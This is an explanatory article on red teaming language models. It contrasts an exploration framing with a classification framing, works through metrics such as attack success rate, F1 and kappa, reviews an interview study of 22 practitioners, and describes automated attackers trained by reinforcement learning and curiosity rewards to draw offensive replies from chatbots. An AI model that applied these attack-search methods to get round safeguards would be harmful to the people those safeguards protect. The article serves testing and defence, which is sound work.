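# Red teaming of language models as exploration or as classification: how researchers from different disciplines frame the task

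## What red teaming a language model involves and how it is scored

Red teaming a language model means trying to make it produce unwanted output, to learn how it fails. A language model is a program that takes in a piece of text, called the prompt, and writes a reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Their users can type anything, so developers cannot check every reply in advance. Testers therefore try to find the bad ones before the public does. The unwanted output may be an insult, a false statement, a stranger's telephone number or help with a crime. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a guide from an association of large AI developers, describes the practice as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure.

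The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for a group that played the Soviet Union (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). Computer security specialists borrowed the term for people who attack an organisation's systems with its permission, and AI developers borrowed it from them.

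Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that, with generative AI, the term "red teaming" increasingly covers provoking a model into hateful, biased or incorrect replies, which an ordinary user might also trigger by accident. Feffer and colleagues examined six published exercises and the research literature, and found no agreement on the scope of red teaming, its structure or the criteria for assessing it.

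### The parts of a test

Suppose a shop puts a chatbot on its website, and the chatbot's only rule is not to insult customers. To test the rule, the shop needs a source of prompts, a target model, a judge and a record of failures.

Prompts can come from an employee playing a difficult customer, a few hundred paid strangers, a file of old complaints, or a second language model instructed to write provocative messages. Any source samples only a tiny part of the chatbot's *prompt space*, the set of all inputs that anyone could send it.

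The *target model* is the language model under test, here the shop's chatbot. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the target as a system with a configuration. This configuration includes the operator's standing instructions to the model and the temperature, a number that controls how random the choice of words is. Because of this randomness, the same prompt may produce a polite answer once and an insult the next time.

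The *judge* is whatever decides whether a reply counts as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues write it as a function that takes the response and the prompt and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. The judge can be a shop assistant who reads each reply, a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier (a program that has learned from examples to sort texts into classes) or another language model with written criteria. These judges will not always agree. For example, a word list would pass "I could explain the returns policy again, but I doubt it would help", which most customers would take as an insult, and it might flag an apology for the shop's "idiotic" checkout page.

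The record contains the prompts, the replies and the judge's verdicts. How a team uses it depends on why it ran the test. A security team uses it as a list of problems to fix, and OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from a foundation that publishes software security guidance, puts reporting and remediation at the end of its eight phases of work. The record can also supply material for further tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, when Microsoft prepared its Bing chatbot for release, it used examples its experts had found by hand as seeds for larger measurement datasets.

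Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, ran an early test that was fully automated. A language model, Gopher, wrote half a million questions that could start a conversation, and a chatbot version of Gopher answered them. A smaller classifier then judged the replies. The researchers had trained it to recognise offensive remarks, using conversations from an earlier project in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots. The classifier marked 3.7% of the replies as offensive, a total of 18,444 failures. This arrangement is still standard, although the models are long out of date.

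### Two framings of the task

Researchers differ over which part of the test is the main problem, and many think it is where the prompts come from. They take what can be called the *exploration framing*, in which red teaming is a search of prompt space for previously unknown failures. No one can try every prompt, because twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10<sup>80</sup> different strings, most of them gibberish. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task formally. The target model is a function from the set of all natural-language prompts to the set of responses, and the tester wants a set of prompts, no larger than a fixed budget, that brings out security failures or misaligned behaviour. In the shop's case, the tester starts without knowing what might make the chatbot rude. It could be a third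 request for the same refund, or a complaint in verse. The tester needs a good strategy for choosing what to try next, and measures it by how often the prompts succeed, how broad their coverage is and how much they differ.

This view comes easily to people with a background in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In that field, "exploration" is a technical term for trying untested actions instead of repeating those already known to bring reward.

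Other researchers use the *classification framing*, in which red teaming means detecting harms that someone has defined in advance. The shop would first define an insult, perhaps with a *harm taxonomy*, a fixed list of categories such as remarks on a customer's intelligence, age or accent. Human annotators would then label each reply in a collection. These *ground-truth labels* count as the correct answers. The shop would still need prompts to produce the replies, but the score measures how well a detector reproduces the labels. The framing comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Sorting texts into classes, such as hate speech and other speech, is one of its traditional tasks.

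*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws the contrast between exploration and classification from interviews with 22 practitioners. The interviewers come from human-computer interaction (HCI), which studies how people use computer systems and how those systems affect them. HCI researchers tend to ask who decided what counts as harm, who did the labelling and which users nobody consulted.

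A single project can contain both kinds of work. Perez and colleagues used a classifier in their search, and chose it over an earlier one because it scored better against labelled data. In the Frontier Model Forum's account of Microsoft's work on Bing, more than 20 experts first probed the underlying model, GPT-4, in an open-ended way to find as many risks as they could. A group of more than 50 then tested the chatbot itself for the risks on the resulting list, and still found new ones.

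Some writers would not call scoring replies against fixed labels red teaming. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary evaluation to running a program's existing tests, and red teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. By that analogy, such scoring is evaluation. But usage is too unsettled for the analogy to decide the matter, and researchers in both camps call their work red teaming.

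### Attack success rate

The most common metric in this literature is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. If testers send 1,000 prompts and the judge flags 180 of the replies, the ASR is 18%.

Papers differ on what counts as one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the attack success rate (ASR) usually describes goals instead of individual attacks. A goal might be "get the chatbot to mock a customer's spelling", and the testers may try for it once or several hundred times. A one-shot ASR uses a single reply for each goal, while a best-of-many ASR counts the goal as met if any reply succeeds. The two can give very different results. If a prompt has a 1% chance of drawing an insult each time, the chance of at least one insult in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>, or about 98%.

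Chouldechova and colleagues analyzed a comparison of two attack methods. One method picked its best result from 392 replies per request and reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 89%. The other was allowed only one final reply per request and reached 31%. The two percentages measure different things, so they cannot show which attack is better.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose human annotators have also read the shop's 1,000 replies and labelled 100 of them harmful, which here means insulting. The judge, without access to these labels, flagged 180 replies, including 90 of the annotators' 100.

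| | Harmful by the labels | Harmless by the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Judge does not flag | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are actually harmful (90 of 180, or 0.50). *Recall*, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the judge flags (90 of 100, or 0.90). The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the judge flags (90 of 900, or 0.10).

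*F1* combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.90 / (0.50 + 0.90) = 0.64

The ordinary average of precision and recall would be 0.70. F1 uses the harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower value and makes it harder for a judge to score well by flagging everything. A judge that flagged all 1,000 replies would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.10, giving an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of only 0.18. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can give a high score to a judge that never flags anything. Because 900 of the replies are harmless, that judge would be right 900 times out of 1,000, the same as the judge in the table.

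The reported ASR for the same table is still 18%, because it counts every response the judge flagged, including those flagged by mistake. Unlike F1, it can be calculated without labels. F1 measures how well the judge classifies responses, while ASR describes how the target model responded to the prompts, according to that judge.

### Agreement between annotators

Labels come from people, and people disagree about insults. Researchers therefore often have two or more annotators label the same replies and report *inter-annotator agreement*, commonly as *kappa*. Kappa is the rate of agreement corrected for chance. If p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and p<sub>e</sub> the share to expect from chance alone, then

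kappa = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

The same table can show agreement between two people if the 180 flags come from a second person instead of a program. The two people agree on 900 replies, so p<sub>o</sub> is 0.90. One marks 18% of replies as harmful and the other marks 10%. If they marked replies at random at those rates, they would both say "harmful" in 0.18 × 0.10 = 1.8% of cases and both say "harmless" in 0.82 × 0.90 = 73.8%, so p<sub>e</sub> is 0.756. Kappa is then 0.144 / 0.244, or about 0.59.

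A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. An annotator who never marked anything as harmful would also agree with the first annotator on 900 replies, but the kappa would be 0.

### Coverage and diversity

The remaining measures describe how widely a test ranges. *Coverage* is the share of a defined set of prompts, categories or behaviours that the test has reached. Testers must be able to count the set, so it cannot be the space of all possible prompts. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) measures coverage over the categories of a safety policy and, optionally, over the languages that the model supports. If the shop lists five kinds of insult and its chatbot works in two languages, there are ten combinations, and a test that gets the chatbot to produce an insult in six of them has 60% coverage. *Jailbreak-Zero* notes that higher coverage may mean either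 a better method of attack or a less safe target. "Reached" can also mean only that the test has sent a prompt of that type, in which case coverage can be 100% without a single failure.

*Diversity* is how much the prompts or the failures differ from one another, and researchers measure it in several ways. *Jailbreak-Zero* samples 1,000 successful prompts for each pair of policy and language and counts the distinct topics. Perez and colleagues used Self-BLEU, which measures how much each prompt's wording overlaps with that of the others; a lower score means more variety. The two methods can give opposite results on the same prompts. A hundred complaints about one late parcel, each worded differently, would be rated as varied under Self-BLEU but would count as one topic.

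A red teaming method can have a high success rate but find few kinds of failure. Perez and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train their question-writing model, with offensive replies as the reward. In the most aggressive version, the share of offensive replies rose from 3.7% to over 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the same word because the model had converged on one pattern that worked. To rule out this kind of result, *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* requires the search to meet coverage and diversity conditions, so a method that finds only variants of one failure does not pass.

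## How 22 practitioners described their work

The contrast between exploration and classification comes from an interview study that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues presented in 2026 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They studied how people create, reuse and evaluate red teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to draw harmful replies from a model. The study covered several topics, including how those people define red teaming.

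### Recruitment and interviews

To find participants, the researchers searched for "red teaming" on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, and on Papers with Code, which linked research papers to their software. They took 100 results from each. Three smaller sites added nothing new. They kept projects on natural-language tasks and left out those on mathematics, code generation, security exploits and tasks that mix text with other media. This gave them 107 candidates. Of their projects, 39 came from universities alone, 34 from universities working with companies, 19 from companies alone and 15 from open-source communities.

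They then ranked the candidates by downloads, citations and GitHub stars (public bookmarks for software projects) and invited 76 people, starting from the top and drawing evenly on those who had built a dataset from scratch and those who had reused one. Twenty-two accepted, 12 of them builders and ten reusers. Three of the 16 people invited from industry accepted, compared with 19 of the other 60.

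Each semi-structured interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers worked from a shared set of topics but added, dropped or adapted questions as they went. They read each participant's papers beforehand and asked about particular decisions in them, because people tend to give an idealised account when asked about their work in general.

Two of the researchers attended every interview and divided the coding between them. They used thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages of a transcript with short codes and group the codes into themes. Each of the two drew up a list of codes from the first few interviews. They then merged the lists, settled disagreements by discussion, and ended up with 47 sub-codes under 21 broader codes.

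They therefore published no kappa for the sorting of participants into framings. Nevedal, Kowalski and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research*, a guide for journal editors and reviewers, argue that discussion among coders often suits interview material better than an agreement statistic. That is reasonable when the aim is to describe what people think, but readers who want to build on the number of participants in each framing cannot tell how close the borderline cases were.

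### What the two groups said

The researchers placed 20 participants under exploration and the other two, P16 and P21, under "inappropriate content detection", which is the classification framing.

P6, who works on reinforcement learning, called red teaming "a very hard exploration problem". P6 explained that since no one can try every prompt, the hard part is designing a strategy for exploring the prompt space. Someone who sees the task this way doesn't need labels at the start and cares about how efficiently the search finds failures, so the relevant metrics are attack success rate (ASR), coverage and diversity. P11, also from reinforcement learning, wanted to "cover the whole space of possible queries" and considered coverage one of the most important measures. P6, P11, P17 and P19 all pointed out that prompts with high coverage can still be very repetitive, because many differ by only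 a few words, and they wanted to balance coverage with diversity. P22 also raised the cost of the search, since large experiments on commercial models are billed per query.

P16 described having one language model question another in a dialogue until the second contradicts itself. Detecting contradictions is an old task in natural language processing (NLP), in which a program decides whether two statements can both be true. P21 studied people who tried to trick a chatbot into hate speech, and connected the work to hate speech detection, another established NLP task. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report that evaluation in this framing relied on harm labels fixed in advance and on measures such as F1.

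Neither of the two is a pure case. P21 called the work "in between those two categories", meaning hate speech detection and the search for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). P16 described using one model to "attack another model to trigger something", which many in the larger group could also have said. The two groups also did not divide neatly over when to define harm. P21 sorted users' conversations into six types of risk after collecting them, while P13, one of the 20, fixed 22 categories before testing began. The labels seem to reflect what each participant emphasized.

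### Whether training explains the split

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that disciplinary background shaped how participants understood the task. Some of the interviews support this conclusion. P21 distinguished between how the project looked as red teaming and how it looked "from the traditional hate speech perspective". P8, who has a background in machine learning, valued improvements in training methods more than research that consists of rewriting prompts, which P8 felt "does not contribute much in terms of technology". P8's remark concerns what counts as a worthwhile contribution rather than how to frame the task, but it shows someone applying a field's standards to red teaming.

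The paper attributes the exploration framing to 20 participants with reinforcement-learning training. But when participants described their own expertise, only four named machine learning or reinforcement learning, and only two of them, P6 and P11, named reinforcement learning itself. Fourteen named language models, large language models or natural language processing (NLP). Both participants who framed red teaming as classification are among these 14, and the other 12 make up most of the 20 who framed it as exploration. P17 and P19, who wanted diversity alongside coverage, both listed NLP.

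However, a line in a table of expertise is a poor record of someone's education. The table omits P17's use of reinforcement learning in a drug discovery project, and others among the 20 may have had similar training.

Both participants who viewed the task as classification have a background in language. If framing were unrelated to field, each of the 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 possible pairs of participants would be equally likely to be the two who took this view. The probability that both would have a background in language then depends on how broadly that field is defined.

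| Group | People in it | Possible pairs within it | Chance that both fall in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed expertise includes "NLP" | 5 | 10 | 10/231 = 0.04 |
| Listed expertise includes language models, LLMs or NLP | 14 | 91 | 91/231 = 0.39 |

If field made no difference, the result would be fairly unusual with the narrow group but would happen about two times in five with the broad one. The study gives no reason to prefer either boundary. A participant who listed "LLM reasoning" or "Efficiency in LLM" may have spent years in an NLP group or come to language models from another field.

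This check is also made after the fact. Anyone who runs it already knows who the two participants are and what they listed, and can easily choose the boundary that favours a theory, so the 0.04 should not be read as significant in the usual sense. The figure also depends on how P21 is classified. If P21's "in between" moved that participant out of the classification group, one person would remain, and the chance of that person falling among the five would be 5/22, or 0.23.

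The evidence about reinforcement learning is even weaker. All four participants who named machine learning or reinforcement learning took the exploration view, as the disciplinary explanation predicts. But because 20 of the 22 participants took that view, there would be a 66% chance of this result even if field had no influence.

### Single prompts and conversations

The kind of test participants worked on divides them by framing at least as well as their field of training does. Nineteen of the 22 worked on single-turn tests, where the tester sends one prompt and judges one reply. Only three (P16, P20 and P21) described multi-turn work, which follows a conversation through several exchanges. Both classification-minded participants are among these three. By the same calculation, the chance of that is 3/231, or about 0.01, which is lower than for either grouping by field.

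The connection may come from how researchers get their material. P21's team collected discussions from an online community whose members were trying to "tame" a chatbot. Researchers with a collection like this can start sorting and labeling it immediately, while those who work with single prompts usually have to produce them first and so naturally think about how to search for good ones.

This explanation is also after the fact, and it has exceptions. P20 studied multi-turn conversations and P19 drew on real conversations between people and chatbots, yet both took the exploration view. The count is also slightly uncertain, since P1, whom the researchers put with the 19, mentioned having worked on conversational red teaming too. Topic and training aren't necessarily competing explanations. Dialogue is a traditional subject in NLP, so training may lead people to study conversations, which may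 then lead them to use labels. Three people are far too few to separate these possibilities.

### Who was not in the sample

All 22 participants had a background in computer science, so the "disciplines" in the study are specialisms within that field. The gap between a computer scientist and a sociologist could be much wider. Fifteen participants were PhD students and three worked in industry. Many had been doing red teaming for only a few months. Seven listed safety or security among their interests, but the recruitment rules excluded projects on security exploits, and therefore many people who attack computer systems professionally.

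Recruiting from public datasets and papers also misses anyone whose results stay inside a company. The ranking by downloads, stars and citations may have further skewed the sample toward people who publish new attacks with high success rates, because other researchers tend to download and cite such results.

The interviews may also be out of date. The paper does not give their dates, but P8 remarked that the field had existed for about a year and a half since the launch of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. So some of the answers probably date from 2024 or shortly after, when testers worked mostly with chatbots and less often with agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy.

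For these reasons, the finding that 20 out of 22 practitioners described their work as a search does not mean that 91% of all red teamers think of it that way. Nevedal and colleagues argue that qualitative research is meant to describe a particular group or problem in detail rather than to generalize statistically, and that adding numbers to it can mislead. The study succeeds by that standard because it documents two ways of describing red teaming and the reasons people gave for them. The claim that training caused the two descriptions needs a comparison that this sample cannot provide.

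### Employers and instructions

Employers may also determine how people see the task. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, including product managers, engineers and outsourced testers. Of the 15 whose workplace the paper describes, only five were university researchers. Six worked at technology companies, two at independent testing firms and two on government projects. Two interviewees said that the scope of their testing depended on what a client or their own organisation needed, for example whether a client's social media bot would spread misinformation. A tester working for a client gets the definition of harm from that client, whatever the tester studied. Ren and colleagues did not sort their interviewees by how they framed the task, so they offer employers as an alternative explanation to discipline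 but do not test one against the other.

The wording of the assignment also affects how people frame the task. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from a general request to make the system misbehave to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories. The general request would push almost anyone towards exploration, and the named risk would push them towards classification.

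To measure the effect of wording without differences in attackers' training, the researchers used a single attacking model. They rewrote instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The model wrote 100 prompts from each version and refined them against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 18.3% when the instructions named only a broad area of harm, 16.1% when they named a subcategory and 17.3% when they named one specific harm. The ASR was 15.1% for instructions that defined harm explicitly and 18.7% for those that did not.

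These differences are modest, and the last one is hard to interpret because the definitions came with source texts that differed in other ways. The attacker was also a program, and people might respond to instructions differently. Still, the experiment shows that results can shift when only the instructions change. Someone comparing NLP researchers with reinforcement-learning researchers, when each group has its own instructions, could easily mistake an effect of the instructions for an effect of the researchers' training.

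### What a larger survey would need

If the disciplinary explanation is right, people trained in NLP should choose classification more often than people trained in reinforcement learning when given the same task. A survey could test this. It would have to record training separately from current research topic, perhaps by asking for degree subject and first research area, and define the groups before anyone looked at the answers. It should also record employer and role, and include people in industry and security whom the interview study missed.

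Every respondent would then plan a test of the same system, such as the shop's chatbot that must not insult customers. A random half would receive an archive of past conversations, and the other half would receive only a box for typing prompts. Respondents would describe how they would proceed and which figure they would report first. Coders who did not know the respondents' backgrounds would sort the answers into exploration, classification or mixed, and report their agreement. If NLP researchers still chose classification more often than other respondents within each half, that would support the disciplinary explanation. The archive would be the better explanation if answers depended mainly on which material respondents received and differed little between fields.

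As for the number of respondents, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a standard formula for comparing two proportions. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it comes to

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

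where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the shares of each field that choose classification. It would be tempting to take these shares from the interviews, where two of the five participants who listed NLP (40%) and none of the others took the classification view. The formula would then ask for only 12 people per group. Naqvi and colleagues warn against exactly this use of small early studies, whose effects are often exaggerated, and advise planning for the smallest difference that would matter. If that were 25% against 10%, the survey would need 97 people in each group. For 20% against 10% it would need nearly 200.

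Recruiting two groups of 97, or 194 respondents, would take about 670 invitations at the interview study's acceptance rate of 22 in 76. That is more than six times the 107 candidates the study's search found, though a short questionnaire might well have a higher acceptance rate than an hour's interview. Colleagues also tend to think alike, so several answers from one laboratory provide less information than the same number from separate laboratories. With five respondents per laboratory and a correlation of 0.05 between their answers, each group would need 117 respondents, a fifth more.

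Coding published papers takes less work. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) coded more than 125 papers on AI evaluation by goals, methods and discipline, and sorted them into six paradigms. Discipline helped to characterise four of the six, such as the one that measures underlying abilities, where most authors came from psychology or cognitive science. It did not help to characterise benchmarking, by far the largest paradigm, with 72 papers. Red teaming belonged to a paradigm with only 13 papers, too few for a comparison between fields.

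The same method could work on a larger collection of red teaming papers, such as the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer, Qian and colleagues gathered. Coders would record the authors' fields, whether a paper tests single prompts or conversations, and whether it reports ASR, F1 or both. They would probably disagree about some papers, as Burden and colleagues acknowledge about their own categories. Reviewers and conferences also influence published papers, and may expect a success rate or an F1 score regardless of what the authors first intended.

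## Red teaming as a search for unknown failures

One reason to treat red teaming as a search is that random samples are bad at finding rare failures. Suppose a chatbot insults one customer in a million. A test of 1,000 ordinary messages would have about a 0.1% chance of catching it, while a service with ten million conversations a day would insult about ten people daily. People who want a chatbot to misbehave also don't send ordinary messages, so testers who want to find failures before they do have to work out where failures are likely and look there. The more usual argument for search is that there are too many possible prompts to enumerate, but that alone is a weak reason, since a random sample can show roughly how often a chatbot fails without covering every prompt.

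The worst failures may be ones that nobody has listed. Perez and colleagues begin with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked the one that users found. In their own automated search, Perez and colleagues picked out the 100 noun phrases that most often made a reply offensive. Of these, 37 did not occur in the conversations with paid testers that they had used to train their classifier. Human testers may also have found failures that the automated search missed, and Perez and colleagues recommend using both methods.

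A fixed set of test prompts also loses value once developers train a model on it. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) used an automated search to collect 1,500 prompts against Llama 2-chat 7B, a small chatbot from Meta. They trained the model to refuse 1,200 of them and held back the other 300. After the training, the share of held-back prompts that drew an unsafe reply fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when the researchers ran a fresh search against the retrained model, 39% of the prompts it collected succeeded, down from 92% before the training. The held-back prompts resembled the training prompts too closely to show the remaining failures.

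A fixed set of prompts can make a model look safer than it is, even if the model never trained on them. Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that worked against Mistral 7B. Those prompts succeeded 96% of the time on Mistral but 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat. When they searched against Llama 2-chat itself, the prompts they found succeeded 95% of the time.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar reason for OpenAI's decision to build an automated attacker: models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in a dataset of limited size and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Fixed datasets do have the advantage that researchers can compare two models directly by giving both the same prompts, whereas an adaptive search sends each model different ones.

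### The formulation of 2022

Later work still builds on how Perez and colleagues defined the task. They look for natural-language test cases *x* that cause the target model to produce a harmful output *y*. Because replies to the same test case can vary, they write the target as a probability distribution, p<sub>t</sub>(y | x). An attacking model, p<sub>r</sub>(x), generates the test cases, and a judge, r(x, y), predicts whether the reply is harmful given the test case.

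The prompts are meant to be natural because earlier methods, which altered a text piece by piece until a model failed, often produced gibberish that no ordinary user would type. They are also meant to be diverse so that the test catches different kinds of failure. The judge, r, can be a trained classifier or a few lines of code that check a reply for a social security number. The search needs only the outputs of the target model and the judge.

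This definition does not specify what r should flag. A search can turn up prompts nobody imagined, but it can detect only the failures that r flags. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier with many false negatives would cause the search to miss whole kinds of failure.

They tried four ways of generating prompts, all with the language model Gopher as the attacker:

- **Zero-shot.** The attacker receives a one-line instruction to list questions to ask someone, with no examples. This produced the half a million questions described earlier.
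- **Few-shot.** The instruction also includes five questions from the zero-shot batch, drawn afresh each time. The chance of drawing a question is proportional to e<sup>r/T</sup>, where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive and T is 0.1. A question with r = 0.9 is thus e<sup>8</sup>, or about 3,000, times as likely to appear as one with r = 0.1.
- **Supervised learning.** The researchers train the attacker further on the zero-shot questions that drew offensive replies. They go through the data only once, to keep it from memorising them.
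- **Reinforcement learning.** Starting from the supervised version, the attacker writes questions and earns a reward for offensive replies. A penalty keeps it close to its starting point, and the researchers tried three strengths of penalty.

### Measuring how much prompts differ

Perez and colleagues used Self-BLEU to compare how diverse the four methods' prompts were. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, gives the share of a text's words and short word sequences that also occur in a reference text. Self-BLEU applies it to each prompt, with the attacker's other prompts as the references.

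Suppose three customers write to the shop:

- "Where is my parcel?"
- "Why has my order not arrived yet?"
- "Where is my refund?"

Three of the four words in the refund question also occur in the parcel question, as do two of its three word pairs. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these shares. If it counts only single words and pairs, the score is √(3/4 × 2/3), or 0.71. The question about the order shares only the word "my" with the parcel question and no word pairs, so its score is 0. By this measure, the refund question is much more similar to the parcel question than the order question is, even though the parcel and order questions are both about a missing delivery.

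*Embedding distance* is meant to capture meaning instead. An embedding model turns each sentence x into a list of numbers, φ(x), and gives sentences with similar meanings similar lists. Researchers compare two lists by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(x′)‖)

The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The distance is 1 minus the cosine, and *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) halves it so that it runs from 0 to 1. If a model gave the two delivery questions a cosine of 0.8 and the parcel and refund questions a cosine of 0.5, the halved distances would be 0.10 and 0.25. The two delivery questions would be the closer pair, the reverse of the Self-BLEU result.

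Both measures compare only the prompts. As Shelar and Desell note, two prompts with different text may still produce the same behaviour in the target.

### Success and diversity of the four methods

Perez and colleagues compared equal numbers of questions from each method with 2,598 questions that the paid testers wrote. They reported Self-BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Three-word sequences that are unique | Offensive questions |
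|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% | 2.3% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| People | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% | 35.6% |

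Few-shot generation doubled the success rate with little loss of variety. Supervised learning raised the success rate by one percentage point but reduced variety more. With a strong penalty, reinforcement learning came close to the human-written questions on both success and Self-BLEU. Weakening the penalty tripled the success rate but made the questions very repetitive.

The last column shows that methods with similar scores can test different things. More than a third of the human-written questions were offensive, so people often provoked rude replies with rude questions. The automated methods relied more on questions that look harmless.

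A higher success rate does not always reduce diversity. With a smaller attacker of 7 billion parameters, Perez and colleagues made few-shot generation favour successful examples more and more strongly. The success rate rose from 5.4% to 13.4%, while diversity, measured by Self-BLEU, hardly changed (33.1 to 33.7). However, the attacker succeeded more often largely by asking more offensive questions, whose share rose from 6.8% to 36.1%.

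### Why a reward for success leads to repetition

Suppose an attacker knows three prompts that make the shop's chatbot insulting, with success rates of 90%, 80% and 30%. Its average reward is 0.67 if it uses them equally often and 0.9 if it uses only the best one. Any use of the other two lowers the average, so an attacker that maximises expected reward should always send the best prompt. The shop gains nothing from seeing that prompt succeed a hundredth time, but would want to know about the other two because the insults they produce may have different causes.

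Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, point out that training makes the attacker's prompts less varied. Once the attacker has found a few prompts that work, training reinforces them, and the attacker may settle on them before finding others because it gets no reward for trying something new. The penalty that Perez and colleagues used preserves variety, but only by keeping the attacker similar to an ordinary language model, which may not be good at red teaming. Repetition remains a concern, and *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the distribution of attacks as well as their success rate.

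### Adding novelty to the reward

Hong and colleagues borrowed their remedy from research on curiosity in reinforcement learning, where programs earn extra reward for reaching situations they have not seen before. Their attacker π receives an instruction z and writes a prompt x, to which the target replies with y. Training maximises the expected value of

R(y) − β D<sub>KL</sub>(π(· | z) ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>(· | z)) − λ<sub>E</sub> log π(x | z) + Σ<sub>i</sub> λ<sub>i</sub> B<sub>i</sub>(x)

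The letters β, λ<sub>E</sub> and λ<sub>i</sub> are weights that the researchers choose.

**R(y)** is the judge's score for how unwanted the reply is. On its own it would produce the repetition described above.

D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attacker's distribution over prompts has moved from that of an ordinary language model, π<sub>ref</sub>. Subtracting it discourages the attacker from writing gibberish.

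**−log π(x | z)** is the entropy bonus, which is large when the attacker was unlikely to write the prompt. With natural logarithms, the bonus before weighting is 0.7 for a prompt that the attacker would write half the time and 6.9 for one that it would write once in a thousand times. This rewards randomness, but it doesn't depend on which prompts the attacker has already tried, so an attacker could keep earning the bonus by choosing at random among the same twenty prompts.

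The novelty rewards, B<sub>i</sub>(x), compare each new prompt with every prompt the attacker has written so far in training. One is the negative of the new prompt's Self-BLEU score against the earlier prompts, and the other is the negative of the sum of its cosine similarities to them. Each time the attacker returns to a complaint about a late parcel, it gets a smaller reward, until a subject it hasn't tried gives a larger one.

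Hong and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, a very small language model, as the attacker. When the target had to continue film reviews, the method drew toxic replies about as often as ordinary reinforcement learning, but with more varied prompts. When two other targets had to follow instructions, its prompts were again more varied and also drew toxic replies more often. The researchers suggest that exploration helps in that task because effective prompts are harder to find. They also tried simpler ways to increase variety. A stronger Kullback–Leibler penalty made the prompts more varied but less successful, and sampling words more randomly produced much less variety than the full method. The entropy bonus alone slightly improved embedding diversity but left Self-BLEU unchanged.

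The diversity results need some caution because the researchers measured diversity with Self-BLEU and embedding distance, the same quantities they had rewarded. The method also found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2-chat, which had produced none on an existing set of test prompts. But the "toxic" replies printed in the paper are mostly confused refusals, including one that explains that college football is not a safe sport, so this result is weaker than it first appears.

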